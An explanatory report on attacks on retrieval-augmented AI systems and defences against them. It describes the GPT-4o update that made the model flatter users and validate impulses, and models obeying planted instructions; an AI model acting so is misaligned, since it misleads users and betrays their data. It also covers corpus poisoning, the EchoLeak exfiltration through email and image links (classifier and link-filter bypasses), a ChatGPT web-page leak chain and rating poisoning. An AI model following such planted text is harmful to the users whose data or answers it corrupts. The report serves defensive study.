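Two common measures of similarity between vectors are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds the results. Cosine similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction counts. For a question at (0.6, 0.8), a passage at the same point has a dot product of 1, while a passage at (3, 0) has a higher dot product of 1.8 even though it points in a different direction. Cosine similarity ranks the first passage higher, with scores of 1 and 0.6. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the dot product easier to exploit, particularly for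 attackers with a copy of the encoder. Both measures reward resemblance to the question, whether or not the passage is true.

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds text to a RAG system's collection to change what the system tells other users. This requires write access, whereas an attacker may manage to extract private documents just by questioning the system. Strangers can add to many collections. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonedRAG* that anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a website for a crawler to find, and that an insider can add files to a company's private collection. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

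### Two conditions for a planted passage

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, but cannot read the collection or query the system's model. To succeed, a planted passage must score high enough for the search to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would score very well but give the model no information, while a persuasive false article might be worded so differently from the question that a search would miss it. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text. The first resembles the question, and the second is a short false account, written by a language model, that supports the chosen answer. In their running example, the false account is that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder can optimise the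 first piece to raise its score further.

The comparison attacks show why both parts of the passage matter. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, the search always retrieved copies of the question, but these copies produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The search never retrieved text optimised only to sway the model, and that attack succeeded 2% of the time. The false account alone filled about half of the retrieved places and succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 97% for the combined passage.

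### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets and planted five passages for each question. The system retrieved five passages and answered with Google's PaLM 2. In the results below, the attacker had no access to the encoder.

| Question set | Passages in the collection | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
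| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded 88 to 99% of the time across eight models, including GPT-4. When the researchers used 21 million passages from Wikipedia, it still succeeded at least 94% of the time. It succeeded less often, but still 52 to 72% of the time, against an agent that could run several searches before answering.

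Millions of genuine passages gave so little protection because the model received only five passages, and in these tests nearly all five were forged. The model therefore had almost nothing to check the forgeries against. When the system retrieved more than five passages, it included more genuine ones, and the attack's success rate fell.

### Why the user's message looks harmless

A guard classifier that reads the user's message would pass every question in these experiments, because the questions are ordinary ones from honest users. The attacker plants the documents before the conversation starts. Checking the reply for harmful content does not help either, since a wrong name or account number contains nothing harmful.

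Zou and colleagues had a model reword the question before the search so that the planted passages might no longer match it. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, because a reworded question still means the same thing. They also tried to detect the planted passages by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, but the false accounts were fluent and scored much like genuine passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the generating model had worded each passage differently.

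A detector for planted instructions would not catch PoisonedRAG, because the planted texts contain false information rather than instructions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a recent defence that reliably blocks injected instructions but is less reliable when an attacker changes a single name or value, such as a bank account number, in an otherwise genuine text.

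Warning the model can make it endorse false answers more often. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, with one planted passage among the five retrieved. According to a second model that judged the answers, Llama-3-8B endorsed the false answer to 61% of HotpotQA questions with the warning and 35% without it. On Natural Questions, the warning raised the share from 42% to 55%.

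### Fuller collections and newer models

The 2024 success rates depend heavily on how often the correct answers appear in the collection. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini, then added more passages containing the correct answers. They also tested CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), designed for an attacker who can plant only one text per question.

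| Natural Questions collection | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG success (fluent-prose version) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| With extra correct passages | 11% | 50% |
| With many extra correct passages | 3% | 20% |

In the original collection, most searches found only one correct passage. The added passages displaced some forgeries from the search results and gave the model true statements to weigh against the rest. A question about a well-known company, which thousands of pages could answer, is probably closer to the bottom row. A question about a small supplier's bank details is closer to the top row, since a firm may have recorded them in only one or two places. Private collections could therefore be easier to poison than these averages suggest, if the attacker can get a document in.

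Later attacks try to make each planted document more persuasive. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes AuthChain, which imitates a chain of evidence in authoritative language. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests a document that names the correct answer, denies it and offers a reason to prefer the false one. This attack had the highest success rate against Mistral-7B on all three question sets, but other attacks did better against some of the other seven models. The denial contributed more to the attack's success than any other component the researchers tested. Because no attack was best in every test, a low success rate for PoisonedRAG alone is weak evidence that a system is safe.

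More recent models are still vulnerable. In *Semantic Chameleon*, a 2026 comparison of poisoning attacks and defences, attacks succeeded in 47% of trials against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% against Llama 4. Each model had only 15 trials, so the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is two trials. Claude's replies broke safety rules in one trial and GPT-5.3's in five, so a model may repeat a planted claim without breaking safety rules. Newer models have since replaced all three.

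Dahal and Xiong also give a reason to distrust the usual scoring, which counts an attack as successful if the false answer's words appear anywhere in the reply. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 HotpotQA replies from Llama-3-8B contained those words, but the judging model classified only 35 as endorsing the false answer and 9 as unclear. Some replies mentioned the false answer in order to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked their own scoring by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 97% to 92%. Nearly all the passages their model received were forged, so it had little basis for rejecting the false answers.

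The error can also go in the opposite direction when researchers test a defence, because a refusal counts as a failed attack. A defence that refuses most questions will therefore appear to work very well. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports that none of the papers it reviewed gave the share of refusals.

### Controlling and recording what enters the collection

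The user's message contains no trace of the attack, so a supervisor has to act when documents enter the collection and when passages enter the context window. Dehghantanha counts the indexing pipeline of a private collection as part of the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. The people who run that pipeline decide which sources it reads, who may add to them and what happens when a document changes. They can refuse a document, but they cannot stop a stranger from editing a public page, so a page that has passed a check needs another when its text changes.

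Admission checks can establish where a document came from more easily than whether it is true. If the attacker altered the price list before the printing firm sent it out, the list would pass any check on the sender. Recording the source, author, date and version of every passage would still help. When someone reports a wrong payment instruction, an investigator can use those records to find the document it came from and remove everything else from the same source.

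The investigator first has to work out which passage caused the answer. One way to test a passage is to remove it from the context and ask the question again. Dahal and Xiong did this for the 90 Natural Questions replies that had changed to the attacker's answer after they planted five passages. When they removed the planted passages, 87 replies changed back. The researchers knew which passages to remove, but an investigator usually would not. Two tools they cite, RAGOrigin and TRACE, are meant to identify the responsible text by estimating how much each document or word influenced the answer.

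A supervisor can also look for suspicious passages before the model reads them. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that examine the pattern of retrieval scores, expecting a forgery built to match the question to stand out. With thresholds set to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean searches, each detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when one retrieved passage was planted. When the attacker planted five, neither detector caught any of the 96 successful attacks, because too few genuine passages remained for the forgeries to stand out. An attacker who learns of such a detector could evade it by planting more passages.

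TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then has the model compare the rest with what it learned in training. It was the most effective of the seven defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. Checking passages against training knowledge is useful for public facts, but not for private ones such as a small printing firm's account number, which no model will have learned.

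### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence that does not need to detect planted passages. Their system, RobustRAG, gives the model one retrieved passage at a time. The model answers from that passage alone or replies that it does not know, and ordinary software combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

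For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. Free text is harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each reply, counts each keyword once per reply and keeps those that reach the threshold

μ = min(α·n, β),

where n is the number of replies other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again. With the researchers' settings of α = 0.2 and β = 3, ten replies give a threshold of 2. One planted passage cannot get a new word past that threshold, but two can. To resist three planted passages, the designers would have to raise the threshold to at least 4, and they would then lose any true word that only three passages support.

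For longer text, the model reads each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. No probability can exceed 1, so a single planted passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, which is not enough to overturn another word's lead if that lead is sufficiently large.

### A vote with ten passages, three of them planted

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and three are planted. The forgeries have pushed out the three lowest-ranked genuine passages, leaving seven. Let a be the number of votes from those seven for the leading answer, b the number for the runner-up and m the number of planted passages. The attacker's best move is to give all m votes to the runner-up. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if

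a − b > m,

which with three planted passages means a lead of at least four. In the table, the leading answer is also the right one.

| Genuine votes for the right answer | Genuine votes for a wrong answer | No answer | Worst result after three planted votes | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 to 5 | No |
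| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 to 3 | No |

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the model, the collection and the defence. Few defences against language-model attacks offer this, since most have only been shown to withstand the attacks they were tested on. But the guarantee protects the answer that most genuine passages support, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers can certify a correct answer in a test because they already know it, whereas a user sees only the final votes, with no label on those that came from planted passages.

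### What the guarantee assumes

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the number of planted passages retrieved stays within a limit, which RobustRAG does not enforce. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a web search. That is reasonable for a search engine that ranks sites by reputation, but less so for a shared folder where any employee can upload twenty files. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, nearly all the retrieved passages were forged, and RobustRAG can guarantee nothing when half of ten passages are planted. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, where nearly all the retrieved passages were again forged, RobustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 31%.

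The limit also has to apply to sources, because separate passages may not be independent. An indexing program may cut one long document into thirty passages. If three of those are among the ten retrieved, a single planted document gets three votes. News sites also copy each other, so one false press release can appear on all of them. With provenance records, the harness can allow one vote per source and make copies with a known common origin share a vote. A copied story with no recorded origin would still count several times.

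An attacker who edits genuine passages can do more damage than one who adds new ones, because the attacker can choose which correct votes to remove. Suppose all ten passages vote, eight for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Editing three of the eight to support the wrong answer produces a tie at five each. If every passage votes, at least nine of the ten must start out right for the right answer to win after three edits.

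RobustRAG also assumes that one passage is enough to answer the question. This fails if someone asks where a film's director was born, and one page names the director while another gives the birthplace. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler steps. RobustRAG can also process passages in groups, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups, and three planted passages could corrupt three of them.

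Dahal and Xiong tested their own version of RobustRAG's keyword method, which was not an exact copy of the original system. On HotpotQA, where many questions require two passages, they planted one passage among five. The method removed the false answer's words from 15 of 100 replies but introduced them into 15 others. On Natural Questions, where one passage is more often enough, the number of replies containing those words fell from 64 to 42. The need to combine passages may explain the difference, though the researchers did not test this.

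Reading passages separately would block a forgery that misleads the model only when combined with a genuine passage. Such forgeries seem to be rare so far. Dahal and Xiong tried to build them for 311 questions and found 7 that needed the genuine passage to work. Most of the successful PoisonedRAG attacks they examined needed just one planted passage and no others.

### The cost in accuracy

Xiang and colleagues measured the loss in performance on 100 questions from each question set and 50 biographies, using Google Search to find ten passages for each. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The last column is a lower bound on performance against any attacker who plants one passage.

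| Task and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one of ten planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Recent news questions, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, keywords (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on questions with short answers. The largest drop for either of the two models in the main tests was seven points, for Mistral-7B with the method that adds up probabilities. Performance fell more on biographies, because a list of keywords loses much of what a paragraph contains. Answers also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

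The guaranteed figures for short answers are roughly half the ordinary accuracy, but they apply to the worst possible attack. The actual PoisonedRAG attack and planted instructions succeeded at most 15% of the time with the defence, compared with 37 to 100% without it. Dahal and Xiong's adaptation lowered accuracy more on Natural Questions. Of 200 questions with no attack, the judging model marked 92 answers correct without the defence and 71 with it, although it gave no clear verdict on roughly a third of the answers in each case.

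Voting suits questions that many independent sources can answer, but it is less suitable for building regulations, where one document sets the legal value and older versions may outnumber it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports that nobody has examined whether RAG systems attribute a value to the document that governs it, even without an attacker. Some forgers also claim to have newer information, so preferring the most recent passage would be unsafe unless the date came from the collection's own records.

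The system should treat the printing firm's bank details the same way as a regulation. If it chooses the account number that appears in the most passages, nine old invoices could override a genuine change of account, and three copies of the altered price list could override the one correct invoice. A harness that tracks the source of each passage can ignore the count and take account numbers only from the employer's supplier record. If that record has no entry for the printer, the system should tell the employee so and omit the price list's number.

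## Retrieval over private data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Planted text in a document collection can mislead the people who search it. If the search also covers private files, the planted text can make the system send those files to the attacker.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can question it, but anyone can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that one email from an outsider could make Copilot send private data to the outsider's server. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

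According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, Microsoft made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws, and Aim Labs released its own account.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network, without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because it counts the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component and includes a small risk of altered data.

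In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of 14 June. Microsoft also confirmed that no customers were affected, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the report from those who found the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use, but they know of no actual theft.

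### From an email to an outside server

The attacker first had to get the email into Copilot's context window but, unlike the attacker in PoisonedRAG, did not know what the employee would ask. Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email covering many routine staff topics, so that different pieces of it would match different questions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects.

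When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, the context window held both the outsider's email and the company's private material. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in the context and write it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and its request carried the information to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, although the employee did have to use Copilot.

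The attacker could take only what was in the context window. Ravia lists its contents as the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. How much an attack exposed therefore depended partly on what the employee had asked Copilot.

### The controls already in place

Copilot had several defences, and the attack got past all of them.

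| Control | Purpose | Why it did not stop the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-only access | Keep outsiders from questioning Copilot | The employee asked the question, and the attacker only sent an email |
| User permissions | Limit Copilot to material the user may read | The employee had the right to read both the email and the private files |
| Prompt-injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
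| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from replies | It missed an alternative way of writing them |
| Content security policy | Limit the sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch content from other sites |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email instructed its reader not to mention it |

The classifier had a particularly hard task because colleagues send each other instructions all day, and a request to compile some project files is harmless when a person reads it. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real prompt injections to train such classifiers on.

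The link filter failed because its rules for recognising links differed from those of the display software. Some text that the filter let through became an image when the browser displayed the reply. A designer can avoid this mismatch by checking the reply after the display software has identified every link and image but before it loads any of them.

The browser's approved list contained dozens of entries, many covering whole families of Microsoft sites. Aim Labs first found a listed service that would forward the request only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found another that needed no cooperation from the employee. An approved list is therefore safe only if none of the services on it will forward a request elsewhere.

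The researchers who found the flaw knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Customers owned the data, but only Microsoft could change the components that leaked it.

### Displaying a reply is an action

Displaying Copilot's reply could trigger a network request that sent data to an outside server before the employee had read the reply, even though Copilot looked like an ordinary RAG system. The attack on ChatGPT's macOS application also sent data out through an image.

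A supervisor that checks replies only for harmful language would miss this attack. The reply could answer the employee's question correctly, with nothing odd except what looked like a broken image. Once the browser had made the request, nobody could recall the data. Complete mediation requires the supervisor to control both the words the user sees and everything the client program loads while displaying a reply.

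### Supervising retrieval and display

The first part of a suitable supervisor is access control in retrieval. Before searching, the harness looks up which documents the user may read and excludes the rest. If an employee without access to the payroll file asks what a director earns, the file should never enter the context window, because a model that has read it may repeat it even if instructed not to. This protects restricted documents from employees, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was allowed to read everything the attack used. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that, for agents, a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

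The supervisor also has to separate outside content from internal content. Ravia calls EchoLeak a "scope violation" because an email from outside the organisation directed the model to use internal data. Reddy and Gujral propose, among other measures, marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This defence fails if the model ignores the tags, which happened often in the role-confusion experiments.

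The stronger proposal is to sort sources by level of trust and draw each answer from only one level. Copilot would use internal documents by default and include outside email only when the user asked for it. It would then never retrieve the attacker's message when answering a question about holiday policy. If the employee asked for a summary of that message, the harness would also have to leave out the earlier conversation, which may contain private material.

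This separation makes the assistant less useful. An employee could not ask in one step whether a supplier's quotation fits the company's budget, because the answer needs both an outside email and an internal file. Sorting by sender also fails when a colleague forwards an outsider's message, unless the harness records where the forwarded text came from.

The third part restricts links and images in replies. The simplest rule is that the client program loads no outside images. If the product needs images, the harness can issue a signed address for each approved one, and a server can refuse any address without a valid signature. An attacker might get the model to write a new address, but the model could not sign it. Links need a similar check because an early version of the attack worked when the employee clicked one.

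Restricting images barely inconveniences users and would have stopped EchoLeak from leaking data automatically. Reddy and Gujral's assessment of these defences is theoretical, as they ran no experiments. In their table, neither tagging nor separating sources stops the automatic leak, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer internal questions. The second claim is right as long as the harness actually keeps such emails out.

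STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later information-disclosure flaw in Copilot, from October 2025, with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak and also no recorded exploitation. The entry attributes the flaw to command injection but does not describe the route, so it isn't evidence that the EchoLeak fix failed.

### Three conditions for data theft

Five days after Microsoft published the flaw, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from a system of this kind:

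- The system has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can influence.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every planted instruction. A designer can therefore apply the test to a system's design without knowing how often the model resists attacks. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security. EchoLeak supports his view, since Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier just by rewording the email.

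He also lists 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude application, so EchoLeak was not the first demonstration of data theft by prompt injection. Ravia makes a narrower claim to novelty, writing that in earlier attacks the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious source, or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

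The makers of these products usually fixed the flaw by blocking the route through which data could leave. That is harder when users connect tools from several suppliers, because no one supplier controls the combination. A single tool can also be enough to leak data. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public reports written by anyone, read private code and publish changes.

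Stolen data can leave through almost anything, and Willison counts any web request, image or clickable link as a way out. The three conditions cover only data theft, so an assistant that has no way to send data out can still pass on planted falsehoods.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's conditions into a design rule and extends it beyond theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

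- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft, which restricts C. Each choice blocks the theft but limits what the assistant can do. With the first, it can't read mail from new customers, and with the second, it can't help with a real inbox. The third keeps most of the assistant's value, but it requires repeated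 approvals, which a user may start to give without reading the drafts.

Copilot had all three properties, but a designer who thought of it as a question-answering system might have counted only A and B, and Copilot would then have passed the test with the flaw still in place. The rule therefore works only if someone first lists every route by which data can leave, including the display of a reply.

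An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair "Safe". An agent with A and C but no private data could still obey a planted instruction to send spam or vandalise a public page. The victims would be other people, which may be why the pair looks safe to the agent's owner. An agent with B and C reads no hostile text but can still make a serious mistake.

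An assistant with A and B can still give false answers. Meta acknowledges this and ranks misinformation in a reply among the less serious results of prompt injection. That ranking is doubtful for the printing firm's invoice, where a wrong account number could do more harm than the leak of a few emails. Meta also says the rule does not protect against hallucinations, excessive privileges or help given to attackers.

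The limit applies to each session separately, so an agent can read the web in one session and use private data in another. But if the agent saves a planted note to memory in the first session and reads it in the second, the second session also contains untrusted text. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. It could, for example, search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The harness would have to keep communication off for the rest of that session, because the web text would still be in the context window.

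### Three controls measured on one service

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, compared several controls on the same RAG service. They filled its collection with 100,000 lines of invented names and US social security numbers, and used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to write the answers. An automated testing tool called Garak then ran five classes of attack:

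- Personal-data attacks asked for the stored names and numbers.
- Latent injection hid instructions inside retrieved text.
- Prompt injection used direct commands meant to override the service's instructions.
- Divergence tried to make the model repeat strings supplied by the attacker.
- Attack generation used a second model to write prompts that might cause particular failures.

The first control was access control, which the researchers modelled by making the private collection unreachable. The second was redaction, in which software removed names and similar details from retrieved passages before the model read them. The third, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked the finished reply against written rules. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

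| Attack class | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Reply rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Moulton and colleagues used these counts to estimate financial losses. They calculated the probability of a successful attack as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts, so that no attack counted as impossible. They ran 10,000 simulations with loss ranges based on published breach costs. The expected loss fell from about $314,000 with no control to $19,000 with access control and $134,000 with redaction, but only to $312,000 with the reply rules. They assigned every control the same $30,000 cost, so their ranking of value for money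 reflects only the estimated reduction in losses.

The result for access control is less impressive than it looks, because nobody can extract records from a collection that the service cannot reach, and the researchers did not measure whether authorised users could still get answers. It is unclear why hiding a list of names would stop all 500 prompt injections. Moulton and colleagues write at one point that the control denies or rewrites unauthorised requests before they reach the model. That could explain the result, but then the divergence attacks should have failed too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that access control prevents prompt injection.

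Redaction worked against personal data because software can easily recognise names and social security numbers, but a merger plan or a secret recipe has no standard form. The poor result for NeMo Guardrails comes from one set of rules on one small model, and better rules might have caught the numbers in the replies.

In these tests the attacker queried the service directly, whereas in EchoLeak an authorised employee queried it and the attacker received the data through another channel. Denying the attacker access to the collection therefore stops direct querying but has no effect on an attack like EchoLeak.

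### Fetching a page can also send data

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested a similar theft against deployed versions of ChatGPT. The attacker controlled a web page that the user asked the chatbot to summarise. The chatbot could read a part of the page that was hidden from the user.

The first test measured how often the hidden text could redirect a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3. An older method, which makes the user's task look finished, worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). The new method, which presents the user's request and the start of the page as an example for the model to imitate, worked in 121 of 168 (72%). Testing a defence only against the older method would therefore have greatly overstated its strength.

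The researchers separately showed on ChatGPT 5.2 that the whole chain could work. The page sent the chatbot to a second page, which weakened the chatbot's refusal to disclose personal data. It then requested another address containing the user's fictitious birthday. The attacker's server recorded all three requests within about five seconds.

The 72% figure applies only to the first step, and the researchers give no success rate for the complete theft. They tested only in Korean, with a fixed form of user request, and found that small changes in tone could affect the result. The study shows that such a leak was possible in early 2026, but not how often it would succeed against ordinary users.

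In this case the data left through the web tool, before any reply was displayed. Fetching a page sends its address to a server, so the address can carry data out. Yang and colleagues recommend rules that keep private information out of addresses an attacker controls, which requires the harness to track data through tool calls. They also recommend showing users any hidden text before a chatbot reads it.

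Meta suggests a simpler restriction, under which a travel assistant may visit only addresses returned by trusted sources and never one it has constructed itself. This would have blocked the request containing the birthday. If untrusted sources could supply addresses, an attacker could prepare twelve pages, one for each month, and learn the user's birth month from which page the assistant opened.

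## Feedback that lasts: user ratings and stored memories

In the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT, data left within seconds of the user's request. Other text affects a system long after the conversation it appeared in has ended. A developer may train the next version of a model on people's ratings of its replies, which changes the answers everyone gets. Or the harness may save a note and put it back into the context window weeks later, usually for one user. Both are feedback loops, but they need different supervisors because ratings take weeks to have an effect, while a saved note can take seconds.

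### How ratings enter training

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores each reply, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The trained model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

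In an example with invented numbers, someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, with the same scores from each signal, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

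### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and more recent data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The feedback loop failed without an attacker, since the users were giving honest ratings.

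The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. OpenAI also gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test that counts approval. The experts' impressions were a more independent check, but OpenAI had no rule for stopping a launch because of them.

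The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional trial phase before some launches, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made these plans within days of the failure, so they are not evidence that the new checks work.

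### Deliberately poisoned ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use ratings to plant a false belief. Such an attacker can choose the prompts and ratings but cannot write the replies, so the researchers asked the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one whenever it appeared. The random choice matters because the model has to give the false reply at least sometimes for the attacker to upvote it, and training has little to strengthen if the model already gives that reply every time.

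The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals. For each rated reply, it minimises

L = 1 − σ(f·β·(r − z)).

The rating f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The quantity r is the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's current probability and its probability when training began. The quantity z measures how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how strongly r and z count. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. For an approved reply, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the reply more likely whether or not it is true.

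Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. They then asked about the planted claims without the attacker's prompt, as any other user might. In a two-way choice, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker had also included the question other users would ask. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

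When the researchers instead asked an open-ended question about what the animal was, the model returned to its original answer, even with up to 5,000 ratings and as many as 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of replies. Insecure code was the exception, as 60% of the model's programs did not check the identity of the server they contacted after 200 poisoned ratings. The researchers suggest that ratings can more easily make a model favour something it already knows how to write than overturn what it knows, which would make code a more realistic target than facts.

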